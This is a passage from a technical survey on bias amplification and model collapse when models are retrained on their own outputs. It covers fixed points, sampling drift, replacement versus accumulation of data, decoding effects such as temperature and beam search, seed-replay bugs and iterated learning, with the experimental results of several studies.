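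A skew that looks constant under accumulation may be growing or shrinking. If a pool grows by 10% in one round and the slope is 1.25, a skew of 5 points becomes 5.1, a change that sampling error would hide. Under replacement, the same slope would turn 5 points into 6.25. Experiments that find a persistent skew in an accumulating pool are therefore weak evidence about the slope unless they report the share among the new answers separately.

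Convergence is slowest when an even split is about to become unstable. For the majority rule, this happens at p = 5/6, where the slope at 50% is exactly 1 and only the bend in the curve pulls the share back toward 50%. Franchini's solution for this case shows the skew shrinking in inverse proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the pool's size. Halving a skew of 10 points would take a pool about 10⁴⁹ times as large, so no developer would ever see the skew fade, even though it is not permanent.

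Slope also determines how much separate runs of the same loop differ. In Friedman's urn, the effect of early chance fades only slowly when s exceeds 3t. Renlund's later paper on limit theorems finds that this threshold is a slope of one half, and that it applies to stable fixed points in general. Below that slope, the share's deviation from the fixed point has a normal distribution in the long run, and for an urn its variance is x\*(1 − x\*)/((1 − 2b)n). At a slope of 0.4, this is five times the variance for independent answers, so the share in a pool of 10,000 varies between runs as much as it would in 2,000 independent answers.

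### Basins of attraction

If a curve has several stable points, the starting share helps determine which one the loop approaches. The *basin of attraction* of a stable point is the set of starting shares from which the noiseless equation leads to it. Unstable points separate the basins. For the majority rule at p = 0.9, the basin of 85% contains every share above 50%, and the basin of 15% contains every share below it.

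Noise can carry a small pool across a boundary. If a pool under this rule starts at 52% A, the chance that B still ends with the majority is roughly 32% when the pool starts with 100 answers, 7% when it starts with 1,000, and one in a million when it starts with 10,000. These estimates treat the curve as a straight line near 50%. Franchini's simulations at p = 7/8, in which the urn grows to 16,384 balls, show the same contrast. When the urn starts with two balls, the early draws can lead to either branch. When it starts with about 1,260, the share stays close to the path predicted by the equation.

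Removing the cause of a skew does not always remove the skew, because the share may already have moved into a different basin. Suppose the power rule applies with q = 1.25 under replacement, with large batches, and 45% of the original data are A. A filter that favours A by 10% raises the share of A to 46%, 48%, 49% and 51% over four rounds. If the developer removes the filter after the third round, while the share is still below 50%, A falls to about 8% over the next 20 rounds. If the developer removes it after the fourth round, A rises above 99% over the same period. An audit after that rise would find no preference for A anywhere in the pipeline, because the skew is now sustained by exaggeration that amplifies whichever answer is in the majority. With q = 0.8, the share would return to 50% in either case.

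A correction in the opposite direction can fail if it is too weak. Suppose a loop under the majority rule with p = 0.9 has settled at 85% A, and the developer changes 3% of the new A answers to B. A's share then settles at about 76%. If the developer changes 4% instead, there is no stable point left in the upper half, and A's share eventually falls to 13%. The threshold is about 3.8%, where the stable point and the unstable point below it meet at a share near 68%.

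The share of A changes very slowly in this region. With a 4% correction, a model trained on data with 68.3% A produces new data with 68.1% A. Even under replacement, the share needs dozens of rounds to cross the region, and a developer could easily conclude that the correction had stopped working. If the developer stops the correction once the share has reached 13%, the share rises only to 15%, the other stable point of the original curve, so A does not regain its old majority.

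### Estimating the slope of a real pipeline

The theory suggests a way to find out which kind of curve a training pipeline has, though this is an inference from the mathematics of urns that Franchini and Pemantle do not test on language models. A developer could prepare several versions of the training data that differ only in the share of A, say 30%, 45%, 55% and 70%, and train a model on each. The developer would then run every model through one complete round, with the usual sampling settings, filters and ratings, and record the share of A in the resulting data. Plotting these results against the starting shares gives a rough response curve. The curve crosses the diagonal at the fixed points, and its slope at each crossing shows whether that point is stable. For instance, if starting shares of 45% and 55% lead to 44% and 56%, there is a fixed point near 50% with a slope of about 1.2, and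 the pipeline would amplify small skews in either direction.

The measurement should use only the new data, since the share in a large pool hardly changes in one round. It also needs many answers. With 1,000 answers from each of the models trained on 45% and 55%, the standard error of the slope is about 0.22, too large to distinguish 0.9 from 1.1. With 100,000 answers each, it is about 0.02. Spacing the starting shares more widely reduces the error further but may hide a bend in the curve between them. The developer would also have to repeat the training at each share, because more answers from the same two models do not remove the random differences between training runs.

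Estimating the curve from the records of a loop that is already running takes less work but shows less of the curve. Franchini points out that the update rule can be solved for f(x), which equals the current share plus its rate of change with respect to ln n. If a pool grows from 10,000 to 11,000 answers while the share of A rises from 60% to 60.2%, then about 62% of the new answers were A. This method recovers the curve only at shares the loop has visited, and real records would need statistical smoothing. A loop that has settled shows only one fixed point. Starting loops at several different shares can show whether another stable share exists.

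Both methods assume that the share of A in the data is enough to predict the share in the next additions, and that the pipeline stays the same from round to round. A new filter or a change in users' habits changes the curve. If developers keep training the latest model instead of returning to the original one, earlier data also affects the weights, so measuring a single round from a fresh start could give the wrong slope. The test models would then need to go through several rounds at each starting share before the measurement begins.

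## Sampling noise between rounds

When a loop copies shares exactly, so that f(x) = x, only chance can change them. Each model gives a finite number of answers, so the share of A among them differs slightly from the model's probability of A. The combined effect of these errors over many rounds depends mostly on whether developers keep the earlier data.

### Replacement as genetic drift

Under replacement, the loop follows a model that the biologists Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright developed for gene variants in a finite population. If a share x of the training data is A and the trained model gives M answers, the number of As, K, follows a binomial distribution with M trials and probability x. The next share is K/M, which has mean x and variance x(1 − x)/M. With 1,000 answers and a share of 55%, one round typically moves the share by about 1.6 percentage points.

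The errors add up because each model copies the latest share and has no record of earlier ones. The expected value of x(1 − x), half the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ, is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each round. If the share starts at 55%, the standard deviation across separate runs reaches 5 percentage points after 10 rounds and 15 after 100.

Eventually one of the answers disappears, an event that geneticists call *fixation* of the other. It takes about

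−2M [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

rounds on average, which is 1.39M from an even split and 0.65M from 90% A. With 1,000 answers per round, an even split would last about 1,400 rounds, far longer than any developer is likely to run a loop.

M includes only the answers to one question, so it can be very small even in a huge data set. If only 50 documents answer an obscure question and the model learns that question separately from others, an even split lasts about 70 rounds, and the first round typically shifts it by 7 percentage points.

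### How long rare forms last

A rare answer can vanish in a single round. If answer B has share x, the chance that none of M new answers is B is (1 − x)^M. With 1,000 answers per round, this chance is 37% if B appeared once in the last round, 5% if it appeared three times, and less than one in 20,000 if it appeared ten times.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally worked out how these chances combine over many rounds in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024). A rare word that occurs λ times in the original data survives k rounds with probability close to 1 − exp(−λg), where g is a number between 1/k and 3/k that they calculate by a simple recursion. Their formula gives the following chances of survival.

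| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

A word that occurs ten times as often lasts about ten times as long. Suresh and colleagues conclude that fairly common words would disappear only after a great many rounds. But a large proportion of the distinct words in ordinary text occur only once or twice, so much of the vocabulary can disappear while the common words are still at little risk.

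*First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how soon a distribution with many forms loses its first one. The formula treats each form as a separate random walk that stops at zero. In a simulation with 100 forms of unequal frequency and a million samples per round, the first loss came after 45.6 rounds on average, and the formula predicts 46.4. The loss came this early, despite an average of 10,000 copies per form, because its timing depends on the rarest forms, which had far fewer copies.

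### Partial replacement and phrases

Riis extends the drift calculation to a public record in which each round replaces only a fraction α of the text. If the new batch contains K As among M samples, then

new x = (1 − α)x + αK/M.

The expected share is again x, and the variance is α²x(1 − x)/M. When α = 1, the new batch replaces the whole record, which is the Fisher–Wright case. When α = 0.1 and M is the same, the standard deviation of one round is a tenth of what it is under full replacement. A form missing from the new batch still keeps 90% of its share in the record, so a later batch can restore it.

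The advantage disappears if drift is measured per new document instead of per round. In a record of 10,000 documents, replacing all of them at once adds a variance of x(1 − x)/10,000, and replacing 1,000 in each of ten rounds adds the same amount. Riis's formula also holds only if the retained documents keep the old proportions exactly. If the documents to be removed are chosen at random, their removal adds nearly as much noise as the new documents do.

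The second part of Riis's theorem concerns models that predict each word from the few words before it. Riis proves that in an infinitely large record, which has no sampling noise, any set of phrase frequencies reproduces itself if text enters each context as often as it leaves it. With two words, A and B, and a model that looks back one word, the only condition is that "AB" and "BA" are equally common. A text of all As, a text of all Bs, an alternating text and every mixture of the three meet this condition. As with shares in Pólya's urn, nearly any set of phrase frequencies can therefore persist, and once finite sampling has moved the record from one set to another, it has no tendency to return.

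Phrases disappear sooner than the words in them because each phrase appears less often in the data. Riis illustrates this with a model of three-word sequences trained on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, then retrained for ten rounds on 120,000 tokens of its own text per round. As rare contexts vanished, the model had to predict from shorter ones, and its prose became more generic.

### Shrinking variety in numerical data

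Drift also reduces the spread of numerical quantities. Suppose a model estimates the mean and variance of a bell curve from n samples, generates n new samples from its estimate, and repeats. Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance tends to zero, over roughly n rounds, while the mean settles at a random value.

The variance shrinks in most runs even though its estimate is unbiased in every round, so that its average over all possible runs never falls. A few runs with enormous variance balance a large majority with almost none. With n = 100, the median variance after 1,000 rounds is about 0.004% of the original. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* proves that, for a bell curve with a known mean, the expected squared error of the variance estimate grows without limit, yet the variance in any given run is almost certain to end near zero. Experimenters who report only averages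 over runs could miss the loss of variety in a typical run.

### Accumulation: errors that stop growing but remain

If developers keep all earlier data and every batch is the same size, batch t adds 1/t² as much variance to the share as the original sample did. The total variance therefore stays below π²/6 (about 1.645) times the original. Later models reproduce each shift in the share, so their answers neither enlarge nor dilute it.

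Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved this bound for linear regression. Each model in their proof fits a linear relation between inputs and noisy labels, then writes the labels for the next round. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the noise in successive rounds, the error in the fitted relation after n rounds is proportional to

E₁ + E₂/2 + E₃/3 + … + Eₙ/n

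under accumulation. Under replacement it is proportional to the plain sum, without the divisors. The table shows the resulting test error as a multiple of the first model's, not counting the noise that no model could predict.

| Models trained | Replacement | Replacement with ever larger batches | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
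| No limit | grows without bound | grows without bound | 1.645 |

In the middle column, each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but the amount of data matches what an accumulated pool would contain. The error still grows without bound, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so quantity alone does not explain the benefit of accumulation. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, purely synthetic batches can keep the error finite if they grow faster than linearly. If batches double in size each round, for example, the error levels off at twice the first model's. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), which also derives a finite limit for accumulation, argues that developers whose batches grow every round gain nothing by storing the old ones.

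*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* extends the bound from linear regression to a large class of statistical models, including the logistic models that form the output layer of most language models. It also expresses the bound in terms of sample size. After any number of rounds, the latest model is at least as accurate as one trained once on 61% of the original sample. The loss is modest, but the synthetic data don't improve accuracy. A pool of 1,000 human answers and 999,000 model answers measures people's preferences about as well as 610 human answers would.

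For a single share, this process is Pólya's urn with answers added in batches. The share settles at a random value, which follows a Beta distribution when answers are added one at a time. The original sample accounts for 61% of the variance of that value, the first synthetic batch for 15%, and all batches after the tenth together for 6%. If people split evenly between A and B but the original 1,000 answers happen to include 530 As, accumulation will keep the share of As near 53%, because later answers add no information about what people prefer.

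Training on the whole pool takes more compute every round, so developers may prefer to train on a random sample of fixed size. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* simulates this for 100 rounds. The variance rises above π²/6 and then either levels off or grows very slowly, but the simulation doesn't show which. For the two-answer loop, adding up the errors gives a finite limit of about 2.9 times the first model's variance. This is higher than π²/6 (about 1.645) because each round now adds noise from choosing the sample as well as from answering.

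### Whether accumulation avoids collapse

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term *model collapse* in 2023. They retrained simple statistical models, image generators and language models on their own output, replacing the data each round and keeping the sample size constant. Rare content disappeared first, and output quality declined later. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that new text on the web accumulates alongside old text instead of replacing it.

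To test the difference, they trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories totalling 470 million tokens. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a freshly initialised model trained either on that collection alone (replacement) or on all the data so far (accumulation). The models became steadily worse at predicting held-out stories under replacement, but stayed as good as the first model or improved slightly under accumulation. The result held at sampling temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, although the models trained under replacement worsened faster at 0.3.

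Their image experiment was less reassuring. They trained a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and generates new images from such numbers, on 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Test error increased under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details like glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. A developer who cares about minority answers would consider that a serious loss, even if the overall error stays moderate.

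Some of the disagreement that followed is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without bound, which accumulation prevents in their models. Dohmatob and colleagues instead ask whether larger training sets still bring a model closer to the truth when a constant fraction of the data is synthetic. They found that even a small synthetic fraction can prevent this improvement, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites their work as evidence that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. The two results are compatible. In the two-answer loop, accumulation keeps the error in the share finite, but adding more model answers never removes it.

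The universality result fixes the number of rounds and then lets the batches become very large, so it does not cover a long series of rounds in which the real data shrink to a negligible fraction of the pool. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) covers this case for models that satisfy certain smoothness conditions. It shows that the batch size n needs to grow only as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds for the error to stay, with high probability, within a constant multiple of 1/√n, however small the real fraction becomes.

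Barzilai and Shamir also construct families of models for which accumulation fails. In one family, the first model is an excellent fit, but the second has a fixed chance of being a bad fit even though half its training data are real. These families are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks satisfy most of their smoothness conditions, at least approximately. Still, the examples show that keeping the original data is not always enough.

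### Learners that smooth and learners that sharpen

The drift calculations assume that a model copies the frequencies in its data perfectly. Benati and colleagues tested this assumption on a small neural network that learned to predict sequences with 30 possible states. In each of 100 repetitions, they retrained the network on 100,000 of its own samples per round until one state disappeared. This took 311 rounds on average, and the times closely followed the drift formula. They conclude that sampling noise determines the timing regardless of the network's design. With 100 repetitions, however, a standard test would reliably detect only fairly large departures from the formula.

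In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) applied population genetics to successive generations of models and found departures from drift in both directions. Two kinds of network that generated sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data. This *smoothing* made them lose variety more slowly than drift predicts. A variational autoencoder lost variety faster, *sharpening* its output towards the most common items. Gilestro trained one on thirty kinds of handwritten digits (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses) and replaced the data each round. Within fifteen rounds, it produced only one kind.

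Gilestro reproduced each departure by adding a single parameter to the exact copier. For smoothing, the parameter is a small rate at which items change into others at random, and for sharpening it is a sampling temperature. Smoothing lowers the slope of the response curve at the balanced share below neutral copying's value of 1, as in Friedman's urn, so a skew slowly fades. Sharpening raises the slope above 1, so a skew that began as a chance error starts to grow.

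A smoothing network may also keep producing every kind of item, but in the wrong proportions. Counting the surviving kinds would not reveal this skew, so Gilestro compares the whole distribution with the true one.

The size and direction of the bias may change during a loop. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) compares several learners with a drift prediction that has no adjustable parameters. OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, lost more rare words than drift predicts when it first copied its training text, and fewer than drift predicts in later rounds. This is possibly because the first copy replaces human wording with the model's typical wording, which later models can reproduce more easily. Estimating the later losses from the first round alone would have exaggerated them.

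### Replayed random seeds

In all these calculations, noise averages out because the samples in a batch are independent of one another and of earlier rounds. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows that an ordinary software setting can break this independence. A computer generates its "random" numbers from a starting value, the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, draws one such number for every token in the vocabulary and outputs the token whose probability is largest relative to its number. If a developer sets one seed for a batch, every answer in the batch gets the same numbers at a given position. If the developer keeps that seed for the next round, the same numbers are used again.

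Liu and Han retrained eight open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the texts, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. They measured diversity as the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. It started at 0.98 or higher. The values below are for two StableLM models after three rounds.

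| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole batch, the same every round | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One for the whole batch, new every round | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| One per text, the same every round | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| One per text, new every round | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Diversity collapsed only when every text in a batch used the same seed and that seed was reused every round. Seven of the eight models lost most of their diversity in that case, but the diversity of those seven stayed at 0.98 or above when every text had its own new seed.

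A simplified formula from the same study explains the effect. If a token has probability p and its random number is q, it appears at that position in a fraction of about exp(−q(1 − p)/p) of the answers. Averaged over all possible values of q, this fraction equals p, so the sampler is neutral. But if p is 5% and q happens to be 0.1, the token appears in 15% of the answers. If the next model learns that share fully and the same q returns, the share rises to 57%, and one round later to 93%. If q had been 1, the token would almost never have appeared. Reusing any q below 1 in every round gives a response curve with stable points at 0% and 100% and an unstable point between them. This happens even though no step in the pipeline favours any token on average.

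Using a new shared seed each round removes the push in a consistent direction but leaves much noise. For a rare token, the variance is about a thousand times that of 2,100 independent answers, or roughly what two independent answers would give. In longer runs with new shared seeds, one phrase spread to 15% of StableLM-3B's outputs by the eighth round, and another reached 30% in Minitron-4B.

After a few rounds of replay, a phrase that spread by chance no longer depends on the sampling seed. When Liu and Han sampled from the third-round StableLM-2-1.6B with a separate seed for each text, the phrase that had come to dominate its outputs still appeared in 46% of the new texts. It appeared in none from a model that had gone through the same rounds without replay. They traced the core of the text on which the replayed loop converged to two outputs that the original model had written before any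 retraining.

Most of these comparisons used a single run per condition. Replay had no such effect at a temperature of 0.7 in the two models tested. Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models became incoherent within three rounds, although the number of unique sequences stayed high.

The problem may have affected published research. Kazdan and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on fixed-size samples of accumulated data leads to gradual degradation, a finding that *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites. Liu and Han examined that team's code and found that it sends 64 identical prompts at a time with the same seeds. In the data released for one round, three-quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han do not estimate how much this affected the results. Their remedy derives a separate seed for each text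 from the round number and the text's position in the batch, which restores the independent samples that the drift calculations assume.

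## Decoding and fitting errors that exaggerate a skew

Independent samples keep a loop neutral only if each model gives each answer as often as it appears in the model's training data. Many models do not, because the usual decoding methods favour whichever answer is already most common. Such a model can treat answers A and B identically and still have a response slope above 1 at an even split.

### The best single guess

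In the earlier example, the photos of nurses and doctors are indistinguishable, and two-thirds show nurses. A classifier that labels every photo "nurse" is right 67% of the time. One that labels a random two-thirds of the photos "nurse" and the rest "doctor" is right only 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9). A developer who chooses the more accurate classifier will therefore choose the one that never outputs "doctor".

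The more accurate classifier's response curve is a step function. It labels nobody a nurse if fewer than half of the labels are "nurse", and everyone a nurse if more than half are. Under replacement, one round would turn a 51% majority for either profession into 100%.

Real photos usually contain some evidence, which makes the step smaller. Suppose 60% of the labels are "nurse", and 40% of the photos give no clue to the profession. The classifier gets the clear photos right and labels all the unclear ones "nurse", so it outputs "nurse" for 0.6 × 60% + 40% = 76% of the photos. Taori and Hashimoto cite a measured case from imSitu, a collection of photos with labels for the activity and the participants. Humans labeled the person cooking as female in 67% of the cooking photos, and a network trained on the collection did so in 84%. The same arithmetic gives 84% if about half of the photos are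 unclear.

### Temperature and other decoding settings

For two one-token answers, sampling at temperature T follows the power rule with q = 1/T. The effect over many rounds is easiest to calculate in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of As to Bs. Raising the odds to a power multiplies the log-odds by that power, so under replacement a temperature of 0.8 multiplies them by 1.25 every round. If As start with a 55% share, the log-odds are about 0.20. After ten rounds, this grows to 0.20 × 1.25¹⁰, or about 1.87, which is a share of 87%.

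The table shows the share of A after ten rounds, starting from 55% and assuming perfect learning and no sampling noise. Under accumulation, each round adds as many answers as the original pool held.

| Temperature | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 55% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 58% |
| 0.7 | over 99% | 61% |

A single round at T = 0.8 raises 55% to only 56%. A developer who tested one model on a thousand answers would not notice the change.

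Temperature acts on tokens, so lowering it can also turn a minority answer into the majority answer. Suppose 40% of answers are A, always worded the same way, and 60% are B, in three equally common wordings that each begin with a different token. At T = 0.5, the weights are 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for B, so A gets 57% of the new answers, and at T = 0 it gets all of them.

*Nucleus sampling* draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 90%. With two answers and a total of 90%, the model exactly reproduces any share between 10% and 90%, but once one answer reaches 90%, the other never appears in the model's output. The response curve follows the diagonal in the middle and jumps to 0 or 1 near the ends, so a rare answer can vanish even from a very large batch. *Beam search* extends several candidate texts at each step and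 outputs the most probable complete text it finds, which approximates the best single guess for a whole passage.

### How much exaggeration can build up

Taori and Hashimoto derived a limit on how much exaggeration can build up in an accumulating pool. They call a training method *consistently calibrated* with error δ if the share in the model's outputs differs on average by at most δ from the share in its training labels, whatever those labels are. On the response curve, this means f(x) must stay within δ of x everywhere. Sampling from well-fitted probabilities meets this condition with a small δ. The best-guess classifier for the indistinguishable photos has an error of nearly 50 points, because it turns a bare majority into 100%.

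Suppose each round adds m human-labelled and k model-labelled items, and let b be the skew of the pool relative to the human labels. On average, the new human items have no skew and the new model-labelled items have a skew of at most b + δ, so the skew of the whole batch is at most

k(b + δ)/(m + k).

If b is no more than kδ/m, this expression is no more than kδ/m either, and so the skew of the enlarged pool also stays within that limit. The pool starts with no skew and therefore never exceeds kδ/m. The latest model can add at most another δ to the skew of its data, which gives

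maximum skew = kδ/m + δ = (m + k)/m × δ.

If the model labels 80% of the new items, the multiplier is 5, so an error of 2 points can grow to at most 10 points, however many rounds follow. If it labels half of them, the multiplier is 2 and the same error can grow to at most 4 points. Without human labels there is no such limit, and a constant error of δ in one direction would add δ to the skew each time the pool grew by a factor of about 2.7.

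The theorem assumes that the model affects photos' labels but not which photos people take, and that δ does not increase as the data grow. It also needs a δ that covers every set of labels the loop might produce. Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from the first model's error on the original data, which may be smaller than the error on later data.

Some classifiers have a small δ even though they always output their top choice. Networks trained until they fit every training example often reproduce the label frequencies among cases they cannot tell apart. A program that gives each new photo the label of the most similar training photo behaves similarly. If two-thirds of the training photos of a certain kind are labelled "nurse", the program will label about two-thirds of new photos of that kind "nurse". Researchers call this pattern *distributional generalisation*. It is a conjecture supported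 by experiments on image classifiers, and nobody has shown that it holds for language models.

### Three retraining experiments

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on three tasks, adding 5,000 new items to the pool each round. In the first, an image classifier started with 50,000 small synthetic images from the CIFAR-5m collection, half of them dogs and the rest spread over nine other classes. After 90 rounds, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy also rose, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the pool had grown tenfold, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the growing skew.

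The larger pool also reduced the calibration error, which kept the skew well below the theoretical limit. When Taori and Hashimoto trained each model on only 50,000 images drawn at random from the pool, the skew grew more and came closer to the limit.

The second task used imSitu photos of activities in which 60% to 80% of the labels were female, and 70% overall. The first model labelled 90% of these photos female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new photos and 95% when it labelled half. In activities with a male majority, the female share fell below 10%. A rule that favours the majority would exaggerate the skew in both directions like this, whereas a general bias towards labelling people female would have raised the female share in all activities.

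The final model overstated the female share by 27 points, 20 of which were present before any feedback. Multiplying that initial error by 5, or even by 2, gives a limit above 100%, so the theorem did not rule out any outcome. By a rough calculation, the pool was about 85% female after 16 rounds at the higher rate of model labelling. As the pool went from 70% to 85%, the model's share rose only from 90% to 97%. The slope in this range is therefore well below 1, and the loop was approaching a stable share near 100%.

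The third task was to complete sentences from the Real Toxicity Prompts collection. In each round, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned the original GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on the whole pool. The model wrote 80% of the new completions. They counted quotation marks as a simple sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7 under beam search and from 0.4 to 0.6 under nucleus sampling.

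A separate classifier marked 23% of completions in the human text as toxic. With nucleus sampling, the proportion began and ended at 14.5%. With beam search, it fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, because that method looks for the most probable text and so makes an uncommon trait rarer.

Quotation marks increased by more than the estimated limit under beam search. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to the fact that beam search has no calibration guarantee. A response curve with a slope above 1 would also cause the limit to be exceeded, because the curve gets farther from the diagonal as the loop moves away from the fixed point, so the error measured in the first round understates later errors. The theorem still holds for the true δ, but a developer cannot determine that value from the first model.

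Following the idea of distributional generalisation, Taori and Hashimoto then deliberately overfitted the language model by training it for five times as many passes over the data, at a higher learning rate. Beam search now ended with 0.8 quotation marks per completion instead of 5.7, and the number grew 1.4-fold over the rounds instead of 2.3-fold. But overfitting also raised *perplexity* on held-out text from 32 to 599. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model at 599 does as badly as if it were choosing at random among 599 equally likely tokens each time. A quarter of the five-token sequences in the model's output also came straight from the training data, compared with 11% before. The experiment supports the explanation for the instability, but overfitting is a poor remedy, since nucleus sampling ended at 0.6 quotation marks without damaging the model.

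### Learners with a bias of their own

The difference between sampling and choosing the top answer also matters when a learner starts with a preference. Cognitive scientists study this in *iterated learning*, where each person in a chain learns a language from the previous person's utterances and produces utterances for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses learners who follow Bayes' rule. Before hearing anything, each learner has a *prior*, which assigns every possible language a probability representing how easily the learner would adopt it. The learner multiplies each language's prior probability by the probability of the utterances under that language, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. These new probabilities are the *posterior*.

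Suppose each learner chooses a language by sampling from the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the probability of a learner having a given language then converges to that language's prior probability as the chain gets longer, provided that the chain can get from any language to any other. To see why, suppose one learner's language is a draw from the prior. That language and the utterances it produces then have the joint probabilities that Bayes' rule assumes, so a draw from the next learner's posterior is again a draw from the prior. Passing on more utterances slows the convergence but doesn't change its endpoint.

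If learners instead choose the language with the highest posterior probability, the amount of information matters too. In a version of Griffiths and Kalish's example with two languages, language 1 has a prior of 60% and each learner hears one utterance. Half of the time, the utterance fits both languages equally well. Otherwise, it indicates the speaker's language correctly 95% of the time. A learner chooses the language the utterance indicates, or language 1 if the utterance fits both equally well.

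The chain then switches from language 2 to language 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5%, and back with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%. In the long run, language 1 is in use 52.5/(52.5 + 2.5) = 95% of the time. A prior of 51% would give the same result, because these learners use the prior only to break ties. If every utterance were informative, both switching probabilities would be 5%, and each language would be in use half the time despite the prior. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths likewise found that cultural transmission can magnify a very small bias towards regular forms.

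Choosing the likeliest hypothesis can amplify a skew even if the prior is symmetric between A and B. Suppose a learner estimates the share of A with a symmetric Beta(½, ½) prior, which puts more weight on lopsided shares. After 6 As in 10 answers, the likeliest share is 5.5/9, or 61%, while the average over the posterior is 6.5/11, or 59%. The response slope is 10/9 for learners who choose the likeliest share and 10/11 for those who sample from the posterior. With 1,000 answers, both slopes are within about 0.001 of 1, so a prior this weak matters only for questions with few examples.

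These results apply to chains in which each learner has one teacher. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, showed that the distribution of languages need not match the prior when learners have several teachers. A model trained on a web crawl is closer to this case, because the crawl mixes text from many models and people.

### Tests on language models

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies iterated learning to language models. By its theorem, if learners share a prior, receive enough samples and choose the most likely hypothesis, the chain ends with all its probability on one hypothesis, typically a local maximum of the prior. If a filter between rounds rules out some hypotheses, the maximum is among those that remain. The theorem is an idealisation, since in the two-language chain above, occasional misleading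 utterances keep language 2 in use 5% of the time.

The first experiment put the examples in the model's prompt and left its weights unchanged. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B received examples of which objects turned on a light. Each model stated a rule and wrote new examples from it, and a fresh copy of the model then inferred its own rule from those examples. The five objects allowed 243 possible rules. Within a few rounds, nearly all of the probability was on a single rule, and this happened sooner at lower temperatures.

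Ren and colleagues then planted a bias by calling one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The instruction was irrelevant to the puzzle, but it raised the probability of rules in which the screen was off. They tried six strengths of this bias. When the examples gave weak evidence, five of the six led to near-certainty that the screen was off. Stronger evidence slowed or prevented the change.

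Checking the rules reduced errors without removing the bias. In chains with no checks, the final rule explained an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight original examples, depending on the model. When an external program tested each proposed rule, the range was 6.5 to 7.7. But the proportion of chains that ended with the screen off stayed the same or increased for every model. Both settings of the screen fitted the examples, so the program's test did not favor either.

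In a second experiment, a model repeatedly wrote 20 new acronyms based on the 20 from the previous round, and Ren and colleagues counted how many were common English words. When common words started at 20% to 50% of the list, their share rose to 93% to 98%. When they started at 10%, it rose to 44%. A rule that only exaggerates the majority would have lowered the shares that started below half, so the rise shows a preference for common words. The four starting shares from 20% to 50% led to similar results, which suggests that the share settles at a single level regardless of early accidents. Passing on only uncommon acronyms kept the share of common words at 50% or below.

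In the third experiment, Ren and colleagues changed the model's weights by training Llama-2-7B over several rounds with DPO on its own answers, which another language model ranked by helpfulness. The answers became longer as their ratings improved. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers limited the increase in length, but a stricter version of the instruction made the answers less helpful. This is weaker evidence for the theory than the other two experiments, because the extra length may have come from the ranking model's bias toward long answers.

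### Whether models sample or choose

The theorem assumes that models update on evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes and then choose the most likely hypothesis. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) supports the first assumption. In its experiments, language models given sequences of biased coin flips updated in a broadly Bayesian way but often started from inaccurate priors.

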